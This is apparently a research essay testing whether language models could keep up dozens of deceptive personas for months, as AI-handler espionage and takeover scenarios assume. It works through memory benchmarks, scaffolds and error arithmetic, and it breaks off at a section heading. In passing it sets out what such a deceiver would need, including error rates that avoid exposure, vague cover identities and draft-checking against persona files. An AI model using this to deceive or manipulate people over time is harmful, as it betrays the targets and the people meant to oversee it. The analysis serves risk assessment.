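# Can language models sustain many consistent deceptive personas over months?

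## The claim that an AI handler forgets nothing, and what it would require

An operator can give a large language model the name, history, habits and manner of speaking of an invented person, and the model will answer messages as that person. The persona is deceptive when the operator presents it to others as real. Fraudsters use such personas to win victims' trust, and researchers use them to study fraudsters. Current models can manage a short exchange with little trouble. It is harder to know whether they could keep up a deception for months with dozens of people at once, any of whom may remember what the persona told them in the first week.

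The question matters for scenarios in the literature on AI risk and on espionage in which an AI system acts as a handler, directing human contacts over time, often under a false identity. The contacts may be paid helpers, recruited informants or victims. A persona's target is a person it is used to deceive. Human handlers have limited memories and find it tiring to keep their stories straight. Some writers assume that an AI handler would have neither weakness, and so would forget nothing and never contradict itself.

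### Where the claim appears

The plainest version of the claim appears in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. It describes a language model that recruits and runs human sources for an intelligence service. SCSP writes that, unlike a human officer, the AI "never forgets a detail". According to SCSP, it can repeat past conversations word for word, keep up small talk with a possible source for months, and keep its lies consistent with its cover story. SCSP also says it can play different personas for different targets and handle dozens or hundreds of recruitments at once, limited only by computing power.

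SCSP cites no test of any of this. It drew on workshops with intelligence practitioners and people from the AI industry, and it introduces the passage as a sketch of what might be possible if technology were the only constraint. The executive summary omits that caveat and describes AI managing hundreds of such conversations. The paper also includes a much more modest fictional case, in which the AI exchanges messages with a foreign researcher for about a week before a human officer takes over with the full conversation history.

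Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, makes a more careful claim. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, is concerned with fabricators, people who sell false information to an intelligence service. He writes that few people have the intelligence and storytelling skill to adopt a persona, maintain it with regular false reports and pass vetting, and that AI makes this easier. AI could do so and still make many mistakes. In Mulligan's example, a human fabricator stays in charge and feeds his own past reports to the model, so he does much of the remembering himself.

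Writing about AI systems that act against human interests mostly leaves out memory. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises, and have those allies rent servers and property for them. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a rogue AI would rely on people for physical work and might build significant trust with someone before manipulating them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares an AI that hires people for a crime with the planner in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan. None of these scenarios depends on perfect memory, but a scheme that relies on long-built trust, or on each helper knowing only part of the plan, goes wrong if the handler mixes up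 who has heard what. The scenarios therefore need something like SCSP's claim to be at least roughly true. The exception is help that requires no false identity. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists paying people and simply asking them alongside blackmail and trickery.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives its fictional AI, Sable, long-term memory, which the other scenarios don't mention. Sable runs on many machines in parallel, and they share memories and what they learn. AI in Context made a 40-minute video from the story and lists its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It dropped the long-term memory for simplicity and turned the single mind into many separate copies, partly to stay closer to current systems.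 The second change matters a lot for a handler with many personas, because separate copies have no access to each other's conversations unless other software passes the information along.

### What a model has to work with

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It can take into account only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and a message that has dropped out of the window cannot affect the next reply. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) states this limit, but SCSP does not. The paper is about romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds a romantic or friendly bond with a target over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. It says that a model can recall earlier details of a conversation "within its context window".

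Software around the model can work past this limit. A memory scaffold stores and summarises past exchanges, then retrieves the relevant ones and puts them back into the context window. SCSP describes a version of this in which a model looks up personal details in a database. Many systems also use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Software that stores every message forgets nothing in one sense, but a handler needs the right fact to reach the right reply every time. With either method, a stored fact can still be missing from a reply because the software failed to fetch it or the summary left it out.

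### Five requirements

It helps to break the claim into separate abilities, since a system may have some of them and lack others.

The handler has to remember what the target said. Gressel and colleagues interviewed a trafficking victim who said that, early in a romance-baiting scam, operators had to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. A persona that forgets a daughter's illness, or asks about it again, loses some of the intimacy that the deception depends on.

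An AI handler also has to recall what the persona said, including its lies. This is probably harder, because a lie told in passing has no source outside the conversation. Writing down the persona's facts in advance solves part of the problem. For *Victim as a Service* (2025), Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues built 37 honeypot personas, fictitious victims that attract scammers so that researchers can study them. They put each persona's date of birth, family, education, employment, finances and favourite shows in a fixed file and gave it to the model with its instructions. Such a file covers only the facts that somebody thought of beforehand. In one conversation, a scammer asked about sleep and the persona gave its bedtime as 23:00. If the model makes up a detail like that, the detail exists only in the chat. Some answers also have to change over time. The same persona gave its age as 53 and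 its birth year as 1972, so after its next birthday it should say 54.

A third ability is to keep the same character and voice. Persona drift is a gradual change in a model's voice, character or claims about itself during a long exchange. A persona can drift without contradicting anything it said earlier. For example, a terse, shy engineer might become chatty and effusive by the second month, which a target may well find odd.

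The handler also has to keep personas and targets apart. A cross-persona leak occurs when a fact, phrase or style belonging to one of them turns up in another's conversation. The obvious protection is to give every conversation its own context window, so that no window contains two targets. This works less well when personas have to coordinate, because they then need to share some information. Shared equipment also creates links between identities. Spokoyny and colleagues had more personas than WhatsApp accounts, so they gave several personas the same gender-neutral first name to let them use one account.

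Finally, the arrangement has to survive interruptions. Compaction may drop a detail, a provider may withdraw or update the model, and a platform may ban the account. Scammers also often ask to move from a social network to WhatsApp, and the conversation history has to move too. As for model changes, many users demanded the return of ChatGPT-4o after OpenAI turned it off, according to Yudkowsky and Soares's website. This suggests that people can become attached to one model's manner, but it is weak evidence about a target who doesn't know a model is involved, because those users knew which product had gone.

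These failures can look alike to the target. A persona that calls a target by the wrong name may have lost the right name or picked up the wrong one from someone else's conversation, and a system designer would fix these two problems quite differently.

### How much text three months produce

If we assume that a target and a persona exchange 40 messages a day in total, and that each message is 25 tokens long (about 19 words), they produce 1,000 tokens a day and 90,000 over 90 days. That is about 67,500 words, the length of a short novel. The estimate is probably too high for the opening weeks. In the sample conversation that Spokoyny and colleagues describe, the two sides took five days to reach the twelfth message, although the scammer later settled into daily contact.

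Context windows passed this size some time ago. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a window of 128,000 tokens in 2023, and Google offered developers a window of a million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Both models are long out of date, so I use their windows only as a minimum. At the assumed pace, a conversation would fill the smaller window after 128 days and the larger one after about two years and nine months. Even at 200 messages a day of 40 tokens each, 90 days of conversation come to 720,000 tokens, which fits in the larger window. Photographs, voice notes and the persona's own file would add to that total.

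The text from one target therefore fits in a single context window. Fifty targets would produce 4.5 million tokens, but a handler does not need to put them all in one window.

Cost is a more likely reason not to keep the whole history in the context window. If the persona writes 20 of the 40 daily messages, it writes 1,800 in 90 days, and the model has to read the history so far before writing each one. That history averages 45,000 tokens, so the model reads about 81 million tokens for one target and about four billion for fifty. Providers can reduce the cost by saving the processed form of text the model has already read. Even so, an operator has an incentive to use summaries and retrieval well before the window is full, and these introduce the failures of memory scaffolds.

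### How small errors add up

Storage says nothing about how often a model gets a stored fact wrong. Suppose that a persona has to restate earlier facts about itself *k* times over the whole relationship, and that each restatement has a probability *e* of conflicting with what it said before to the same target. Such a conflict is a self-contradiction. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of getting through without any is

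(1 − *e*)^*k*

With an error rate of 1%, a persona that makes 100 restatements has about a 37% chance of never contradicting itself. A handler with 50 such personas would make 5,000 restatements and about 50 contradictions, and only about 18 of the personas would have none.

These inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of any real model. The formula still shows how low the error rate would have to be for the strong version of the claim to hold. For a 95% chance that 50 personas make no contradictions in a total of 5,000 restatements, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

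A handler can improve the odds by lowering *k* as well as *e*. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about being made to play a persona who worked in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask for many details. A vague persona with a dull job has less to restate, but it also has less to say, which may matter over several months of daily conversation.

### Contradiction and exposure

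A contradiction does damage only if the target notices it and does not explain it away. People misremember, mistype and exaggerate, and targets often forgive this. Human operators in scam compounds handle dozens of chats at a time, and their employers evidently make money without perfect consistency. Suppose only 2% of contradictions lead to exposure, where the target concludes that the persona is false. In the example above, 50 contradictions would produce one expected exposure. The table shows how the expected number of exposures changes with the error rate, keeping 50 personas, 100 restatements each and the 2% share.

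| Error rate per restatement | Chance that a given persona never contradicts itself | Expected contradictions, all personas | Expected exposures | Chance of at least one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 250 | 5 | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 50 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5 | 0.1 | 10% |

On these assumptions, the model can make errors much more often if the handler only needs to avoid exposure. An error rate of about one in 2,000 would give a 95% chance that no target sees through any of the 50 personas.

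The assumption that 2% of contradictions come to light is the least certain number in the calculation, and the rate is unlikely to stay constant. Spokoyny and colleagues write that scammers invest effort in a supposed victim only after early probing has confirmed a coherent identity, so a contradiction in the first days may do more damage than one in the third month. Written conversations also leave a record that a suspicious target can reread. SCSP warns that stored data can expose a human officer years later, when an AI connects an old and harmless-looking trace to secret work. A chat log is the same kind of trace, so the warning fits poorly with the paper's confidence in AI cover stories. Mulligan recommends that intelligence services use AI to check whether their sources are genuine. If targets or platforms did the same with their correspondents, far more than 2% of contradictions might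 come to light. A persona can also be exposed without contradicting itself, for instance when it cannot appear on a video call.

An AI handler's errors are also likely to be linked. Within one conversation, if a summary mistakenly records a sister as a brother, every later reply that relies on the summary will repeat the error. Across conversations, a handler would probably run many copies of the same model, and these are likely to share the same weaknesses. If the model tends to confuse the order of past events, it will tend to do so in all 50 conversations. An update that changes its tone would change all 50 voices on the same day.

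If the average rates stay the same, shared faults of this sort don't change the average number of exposures, but they make exposures more likely to happen together. In an extreme case, there is a 2% chance that a single fault exposes all 50 personas at once, and otherwise none are exposed. The expected number of exposures is still one, but in most runs the handler would appear to have a perfect memory.

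The damage from exposing one persona depends on whether the personas are connected. If 50 personas each deceive a different person independently, exposing one ends only one relationship. Personas can also be coordinated. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory and coordinate toward shared objectives with little human oversight. The paper is about political manipulation, but a handler could use the same arrangement on a single target, with one persona posing as an adviser and four others as satisfied clients. Each persona's story must then be consistent with the others' as well as with itself. Five personas form 10 pairs that could conflict, and 50 form 1,225.

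If a target who sees through one persona also drops everyone who vouched for it, one exposure in a group of five means losing all five personas. In a single network of 50, it means losing all 50. The chance of that in the table is 63% for an error rate of 1%, even before counting conflicts between personas. A target with doubts about one persona may accept reassurance from another, but for the network of 50 to lose no more personas on average than 50 isolated ones, this mutual support would have to cut the share of contradictions that lead to exposure from 2% to about 0.04%.

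## Tests of recall when the whole conversation is in view

Whether an AI handler could avoid contradicting itself depends largely on how often the model gets an earlier fact wrong. This is simplest to test when the whole conversation is in the model's context window, because no summary or search can lose information. Researchers give the model a long chat history, ask a question about it and mark the answer.

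A model can realistically have its whole conversation with a single target in view, because three months of messages fit easily in one context window. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, 400,000 for GPT-5.2 and 1.05 million for Gemini 3 Flash.

### How a model uses a long context

A model writes its reply one token at a time. Before writing each token, it processes the text in its window using a mechanism called attention. It compares the current point in the text with every earlier token and gives each one a match score, *s*. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. The weight of token *i* among *n* tokens is

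*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

Because the weights have a fixed total, irrelevant text takes some of the weight away from the relevant fact. Suppose one token holds the fact and scores 10 points more than each of the others. It gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 20% among 90,000 (three months of conversation), and 2% among a million. Real models do far better, because they repeat the process many times and training widens the gap in scores (another 4.5 points would restore the 96% at 90,000 tokens). But the calculation shows how a fact can be in the window and still have little effect on the reply.

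Models also tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long context, a problem known as "lost in the middle". *MemMachine* (2026) cites this as a reason to use a memory system, though it presents one of its own. A persona's fixed file would normally sit at the start of the window and the newest messages at the end, so the model is most likely to miss facts mentioned in passing weeks earlier.

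Similar passages can distract the model too. If a target asks how the persona spent its birthday, every message about anyone's birthday is a partial match. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Back to Basics* that GPT-4o-mini answered better when it read only the chat session containing the evidence than when it also read irrelevant sessions.

Some questions are harder because no single message contains the answer. The model may have to add up events from several weeks, or work out a date from "last Saturday". When a fact has changed, both the old and the new version match the question, so the model has to identify which came later.

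### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Two benchmarks dominate this research. The first, LoCoMo, consists of conversations between two invented characters. According to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), LoCoMo's makers gave two AI agents a persona each and a timeline of life events, and people then checked that the resulting dialogue was consistent. The public version has 1,986 questions and 10 conversations, which average 27 sessions and just under 21,000 tokens. At the 1,000 tokens a day assumed earlier, each conversation represents about three weeks of chat.

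*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on LoCoMo with the full history in view. The table gives the scores of two of these models out of 100. The charity race example comes from the benchmark, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Question type | Example | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop: one session holds the answer | What is Ana's dog called? | 80 | 78 |
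| Multi-hop: several sessions hold parts of it | Which countries has Ana visited? | 54 | 52 |
| Temporal | When did Melanie run a charity race? | 59 | 74 |
| Open-domain: needs general knowledge as well | Would Ana enjoy a steakhouse? (She is vegetarian.) | 73 | 64 |
| Adversarial: rests on something false | Why did Ana sell her boat? (She never had one.) | 37 | 73 |
| Average | | 62 | 72 |

A perfect model might not score 100, because the answer key has mistakes. Melanie said she ran the race on Saturday, but the key gives Sunday. Two human markers who followed it marked a correct answer as wrong.

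*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is longer and imitates the use of a chat assistant. It has 500 questions, each with its own chat history. The simulated user mentions the relevant facts indirectly, for example by saying that a car is new while asking for help with insurance. Each history mixes these sessions with unrelated ones. The smaller version has about 48 sessions and 104,000 tokens per question, or three and a half months at the assumed pace. The larger one has about 475 sessions and a little over a million tokens by the count in *Back to Basics*, although *LongMemEval* reports 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens.

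The next table gives the number of questions of each type, from *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Zhou and Han, 2025). The scores come from *AMA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and are for GPT-4o-mini with the full history of the smaller version. All the examples are illustrative.

| Question type | Example | Questions | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
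| What the user said | What breed is my dog? | 64 | 81% |
| What the assistant said | Which hotel did you recommend? | 56 | 82% |
| User's preferences | What should I cook tonight? (The user dislikes fish.) | 30 | 30% |
| Several sessions | How many weddings have I been to this year? | 121 | 41% |
| Changed facts | Where do I work now? | 72 | 77% |
| Time | How long after moving house did I get the dog? | 127 | 37% |
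| All | | 470 | 55% |

The counts leave out 30 questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat the user never mentioned, though the scores appear to include them.

Much of the difficulty comes from the text surrounding the evidence. GPT-4o answered 87% of LongMemEval's questions correctly when it saw only the sessions with the evidence, but 61% when it saw the whole history. Newer models show the same weakness. In *MemOps* (2026), which uses different questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 92% with the evidence close by to 79% with a long context, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 85% to 66%. Open models can do much worse. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four of them on full LongMemEval histories, and they scored between 19% and 38%.

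Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues report 72% on LoCoMo for GPT-4o-mini with the full history, while *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports 33% for a full-history baseline that appears to use the same model. Papers use different instructions, different marking and sometimes different subsets of the questions, so a gap of a few points between two papers means little. Stronger models have since replaced nearly all of those tested here and probably do better.

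### Remembering its own inventions

These tests were built for assistants, which mainly need to remember their users. Only 56 of the 470 questions in the table (12%) are about what the assistant said. LoCoMo does not test whether a model remembers its own statements, because the model reads a conversation between two other people. A deceiver, however, must above all remember what it has made up. A persona that changes its story about where it went to school gives the target a reason to doubt that it exists, while forgetting where the target went to school makes it seem inattentive.

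GPT-4o-mini recalled what the assistant had said about as well as what the user had said. At least when the text is still in view, this is mild evidence against my earlier suggestion that a model would probably find it harder to recall its own lies. The evidence is only mild because the assistant's statements in LongMemEval are things like advice and recommendations, which are often the main point of the session, unlike a bedtime that a persona mentions once in passing.

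This 18% error rate measures something different from the rates in the earlier table of exposures, where the worst case assumed 5% and 18% would be disastrous for a handler. LongMemEval's questions are deliberately hard, and "I don't remember" counts as wrong, whereas a persona can often get away with a vague answer. Most of what a persona has to repeat, such as its name and job, is also much easier to recall, and would be in its fixed file anyway.

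LoCoMo's adversarial questions are closer to the trick questions a suspicious target might ask, such as "How is your brother?" when the persona has never mentioned one. GPT-4.1 handled only 37% of these questions correctly, though it scored 80 on simple recall. Many papers leave this category out, including *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* and one by Zhou and Han, so their overall LoCoMo scores don't cover it. Li and colleagues also found that models do better on adversarial and temporal questions when the instructions reveal which type is coming, which a target would not do.

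### Facts that nobody asks about

A persona can contradict itself even when no one asks about its past. If it has said it is afraid of flying and the target later suggests a weekend in Lisbon, it should hesitate. The invitation doesn't mention the fear, so the model has to make the connection unprompted.

Locomo-Plus tests this kind of memory. Li and colleagues wrote short exchanges in which a speaker reveals a goal, a state of mind, a value or a reason for something. They inserted these into LoCoMo conversations and added a later message that depends on the earlier one but shares little of its wording. In their example, a user says they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a new TV series. A reply passes if it takes the exam into account.

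Every model did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best, scored 26, compared with 72 on the ordinary LoCoMo questions. GPT-4o scored 21 and GPT-4.1 scored 19. The researchers also varied the length of the conversation, using 100 cases for each kind of memory. As the conversation grew, recall of simple facts held up well, recall of events declined steadily, and performance on the uncued cases fell sharply.

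This is probably the most worrying result for a handler, although the test may be too strict. A friend might reasonably recommend a TV series without bringing up an exam, and it isn't clear how well people would score. An AI model marked the replies, and it agreed fairly well with two human markers. The test is about what the other speaker revealed, so it doesn't directly show how often a persona would act against its own story. A handler could reduce the problem, at least for facts in the persona's file, by having the model check each draft against the file before sending it.

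### A million tokens and beyond

A conversation would reach a million tokens only after years of contact or with a very talkative target. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, built a benchmark called BEAM with 100 conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens. They criticised earlier benchmarks for joining unrelated sessions, which makes the relevant part easier to pick out. Each BEAM conversation follows one simulated user through a continuous story. This is more like a long deception, where hundreds of messages cover the same few topics.

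Given the whole conversation, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 24% at 100,000 tokens, 26% at 500,000 and 20% at a million. GPT-4.1-nano averaged 24%, 19% and 19% at the same lengths. Both models have windows of a million tokens, so they scored poorly even when the whole conversation fit. Accuracy did not always fall as conversations got longer, and Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly higher at a million tokens than at 100,000. These models were small or already dated, and the questions were probably hard at any length, since scores were low even on the shortest conversations. At 10 million tokens none of the models could read the whole conversation, and all four averaged between 10% and 13% on the most recent part.

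The same problem affects full-history results on the larger version of LongMemEval. *Where to Look and What to Use* reports a score of 12%, but it limited the input to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the history. The score is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model remembers text it can see.

BEAM is one of the few benchmarks that test how models handle contradictions. The simulated user makes two conflicting statements far apart in the conversation, and a later question touches on both. To score well, the model has to notice the conflict and deal with it. No model scored above about 5% at any conversation length, even with a memory system. This may be partly because models pick one version and answer confidently without mentioning the other. An AI handler that did this would miss its chance to explain away a slip before the target noticed it.

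### Months of work and hours of difficulty

All these benchmarks test recall of a history that someone else wrote, whereas a model playing a persona writes half of the history itself. If it wrongly writes in week three that the persona has two children, that mistake will be in the text it reads in week four, alongside the correct version.

Tests of long-running agents come closer to this situation, because a model's earlier actions affect what it faces later. In the current version of Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. The score depends on planning and bargaining as well as memory, so a model that forgets what it told a supplier in March can still finish the year with a profit. A good result would show that a model can keep pursuing a goal over a long period, but not that it told every supplier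 the same thing.

The time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, are even less suited to the question. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. The model itself may finish those tasks in minutes, so a horizon of three months would not show that it could maintain a persona for that long.

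Running a persona is not a very long task. If a person took one minute to write each of its 1,800 messages over 90 days, the work would take 30 hours. Each message is easy to write, but it is hard to keep them all consistent across gaps of days or weeks while another person chooses the topics. A 50% success rate is also far too low a standard for a handler with 50 personas.

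## Tests of memory scaffolds

With a memory scaffold, the model reads a few hundred or a few thousand tokens before each message instead of the full conversation. This removes much of the irrelevant text that hurt performance in the full-history tests, but the scaffold can lose or change a fact long before anyone asks about it.

### A sister's name, from week 1 to week 9

Suppose a persona mentions in week 1 that its sister Ruth is staying until Sunday. The persona's file doesn't include a sister, so the model has made her up. In week 9 the target asks, "What was your sister's name again?" A typical scaffold takes five steps to get from the first message to the reply.

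After each session, a memory scaffold first has a model read the text and record the facts that seem worth keeping. If a persona mentioned a visit from its sister Ruth, the model may ignore the visit as trivial or record a family visitor without a name. If the target also has a sister, the model may record Ruth as the target's sister. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *HaluMem*, where a user's friends are Linda and Joseph, but the AI refers to them as Linda and Mark, and the memory system stores Mark.

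The scaffold then stores the fact, usually with a date and a label. If it also deletes the original message, nobody can correct a mistake in the extraction. If several personas share the store, a wrong label can leak a fact from one persona to another.

The third step is updating. In week 5 the persona says that its sister has moved from York to Leeds. The scaffold compares this with its existing entries, then adds, changes or deletes entries. It might replace "sister Ruth, lives in York" with "sister lives in Leeds" and lose her name.

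In week 9 the scaffold has to retrieve the entry. Many scaffolds convert each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They convert the new message in the same way and look for the entries with the highest cosine similarity,

cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

where *q* is the embedding of the message and *m* that of a memory. Only the top few entries reach the model. Several messages about the target's sister could push Ruth off the list.

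Finally, the model writes the reply. It may use the wrong entry even when it has the right one. If it has no useful entry, it may invent another name for the sister, such as Claire. The scaffold could then store Claire as well, so the persona's memory would contain two names for the same sister.

If each of the five steps works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the right name reaches the target 95% of the time. If each step works 95% of the time, that falls to 77%. Repetition helps because the scaffold has many chances to record the name of a sister who is mentioned every week.

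### The main designs

| Design | What it might keep about Ruth | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history with search | The original message | The search misses it or returns similar messages |
| Running summary | "A relative visited" | Each rewrite drops names and dates |
| Fact store | "Sister: Ruth" | The extractor skips the fact, or an update overwrites it |
| Graph of people and events | Links between the persona, Ruth and the visit | The software confuses two people or splits one person in two |
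| Profile file that the model edits | A line in the persona's profile | The model overwrites or removes the line |

Real systems often combine these designs. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, compare several systems and argue for their own. In Mem0, a model adds, updates or deletes entries in a store of facts, and Zhu and Wu say an update leaves no trace of the old value. Memobase keeps a profile of each user, overwrites old values and deletes the original messages after processing them. Zep uses a graph and marks outdated links as invalid without deleting them. Mastra keeps a running log in the context window, and a model rewrites the log when it gets too long. Gressel and colleagues' romance-baiting agent used daily summaries.

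Overwriting old facts in memory is a bigger problem for a deceiver than for an assistant. An assistant usually only needs to know where the user's sister lives now, but a model playing a persona also needs a record of what it said earlier about the persona's sister, because the target may reply, "I thought she lived in York?" If the memory store holds only the latest answer, Leeds, the model can't tell whether the target has misremembered or is referring to an earlier version of the story.

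### Missing and false memories

Chen and colleagues checked what each system had stored and updated along the way, because marking only the final answer, as most benchmarks do, doesn't show where a fact was lost. They simulated 20 users, each with about 160,000 tokens of conversation, and used GPT-4o to write the answers and mark the results.

| System | Facts captured | Relationship facts captured | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
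|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 62% | 62% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 28% | 26% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 21% | 16% | 54% |
| Memobase | 15% | 7% | 5% | 35% |

MemOS did best, but some of the researchers also work on it, so these results need an outside check. Ruth's name would count as a relationship fact, and three of the four systems captured fewer than a third of those. The systems mostly made no update, often because they had never stored the old fact, and they rarely made a wrong one.

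A longer version of the test padded each history to a million tokens with irrelevant material, such as mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Mem0's capture rate fell from 43% to 3%, while MemOS's rose to 82%. Chats with a target would contain less such material, so Mem0's drop may not carry over to them.

Chen and colleagues also had the AI say false things about the user that the user neither confirmed nor denied. Memobase kept 81% of these out of its memory. MemOS, which captured the most true facts, kept out only 45%, and 29% in the longer test.

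Whatever a persona has told the target about itself is now part of its story, so the usual advice to distrust the AI's statements is wrong for personas. A scaffold that relies only on the other speaker's statements could discard Ruth entirely. HaluMem doesn't show how often this would happen, because its false statements were about the user.

### Memories that go out of date

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that tests how systems handle facts that stop being true. It simulates ten users whose preferences, activities and goals change over a week, a month or a quarter. About a third of the changes to their records are updates or deletions.

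Ordinary marking can give full credit to an answer that includes both the current fact and an outdated one. Memora subtracts a penalty:

score = max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *F*))

Here *P* is the share of required facts in the answer, *F* is the share of outdated facts that the answer leaves out, and *λ* is the proportion of the marking criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose a question about Ruth's home has one required fact, Leeds, and one outdated fact, York. An answer that gives both as her current home has *P* = 1, *F* = 0 and *λ* = ½, so it scores ½.

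Uddin and colleagues tested four plain models, which read as much of the history as fit in their context windows, and six memory agents. The table gives some of the scores out of 100, with the weekly score before the quarterly one. The plain models' scores are for runs without extra reasoning.

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 → 23 | 55 → 53 | 5 → 1 |
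| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 → 21 | 44 → 44 | 7 → 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20 → 17 | 45 → 53 | 7 → 4 |
| A-Mem | 72 → 41 | 35 → 35 | 2 → 5 |
| LangMem | 71 → 39 | 49 → 34 | 30 → 11 |
| Mem0 | 40 → 20 | 53 → 38 | 16 → 2 |
| MemoBase | 44 → 15 | 69 → 46 | 18 → 1 |

All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than GPT-5.2, so a scaffold can evidently make up for a weak model on memory tasks. But the agents got worse as the history grew, partly because they reused more outdated memories. The researchers traced 16 of the 25 bad recommendations they examined to facts that the agent should have dropped. All 25 reasoning errors they examined came from retrieving only part of the evidence.

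Memora's weekly scores are a better guide to a three-month deception than its quarterly scores. Its users have about 22 sessions a day, so one week contains roughly 2,500 turns. At 40 messages a day, a persona and a target would take about two months to exchange that many messages, and about two years to match the quarterly version. Memora also leaves out social relationships, so it has no questions about anyone like Ruth.

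Uddin and colleagues did not include a system of their own in the comparison. Three AI models graded the answers by majority vote, and their decisions matched human judgments 88% of the time.

### The best scores, and who reported them

Agent Zero Memory combines a timeline of events, a graph and a set of curated documents, and searches all three before answering. Zhu and Wu, who work for its developer, Zero Labs, report that it scored 95.6% on LongMemEval using GPT-5.5 and 93.6% on LoCoMo using Claude Sonnet 5. These are the highest scores among the 2026 results they compare. An AI judge marked the answers under each benchmark's rules, and Zhu and Wu report only a single run.

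Reported scores on LongMemEval are 94.9% for Mastra and 91.4% for Hindsight, and on LoCoMo they are 92.5% for Mem0 and 92.2% for ByteRover. Each of those tests had its own setup, so the order of the top systems means little. Agent Zero leads Mastra by about four of LongMemEval's 500 questions, a gap that chance could easily explain.

Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Beyond Memory Construction*, because they ran several systems on LongMemEval with the same models, using GPT-5-mini to write the answers and GPT-4.1-mini to mark them. However, they built the winning system, Threader, themselves. They also trained part of it on LongMemEval's session boundaries, which may have helped it.

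| System | What the user said | What the assistant said | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threader | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| EverMemOS | 96% | 80% | 85% |
| Self-RAG | 93% | 96% | 77% |
| MemU | 87% | 82% | 72% |
| MemOS | 83% | 89% | 68% |
| A-Mem | 89% | 98% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 81% | 43% | 57% |

Mem0's 57% here is far below the 92.5% that Zhu and Wu list for it on LoCoMo. The two figures come from different benchmarks and models, so they don't directly conflict. However, *ATANT v1.1* (2026) says that several practitioners failed to reproduce published LoCoMo scores with Mem0's open-source test code. It also describes a bug in that code that marks every reply wrong when the answer key is blank.

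### Errors in the answer keys

The LoCoMo answer key also contains errors. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports them for 99 of 1,540 questions. With strict marking, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%, which is Agent Zero's score. Agent Zero may still have answered some questions incorrectly, because a system can also gain points by repeating the key's mistakes or through lenient marking. A separate check in *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 wrong answers among 314, a similar rate.

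Some of the errors are debatable. *Mnemosyne* (2025) discusses a question about what John's degree might be in. The answer key lists political science and related subjects, so the Mnemosyne system got no credit for answering mechanical engineering, although the researchers saw a clear argument for that answer in the conversation.

AI judges can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Penfield Labs found that a LoCoMo judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. In *LazyMem*'s audit, the judge disagreed with people on 294 of 3,768 LoCoMo decisions, and in 293 of those it rejected an answer that people accepted. *LazyMem*'s audit used answers from real systems, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

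LoCoMo's adversarial questions are also a poor test of a scaffold. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) leaves them out because the scoring rule gives a point for replying that no information is available, so a system that had lost the whole conversation could get full marks on them. LoCoMo also has only ten conversations, so developers can easily tune a system to it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) acknowledges that all ten were visible during its system's development.

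LongMemEval seems to have fewer problems than LoCoMo, though *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) notes a few reports of errors in its answer key. *LazyMem*'s judge agreed with people on 97% of LongMemEval decisions, compared with 92% for LoCoMo.

### The case for searching the original text

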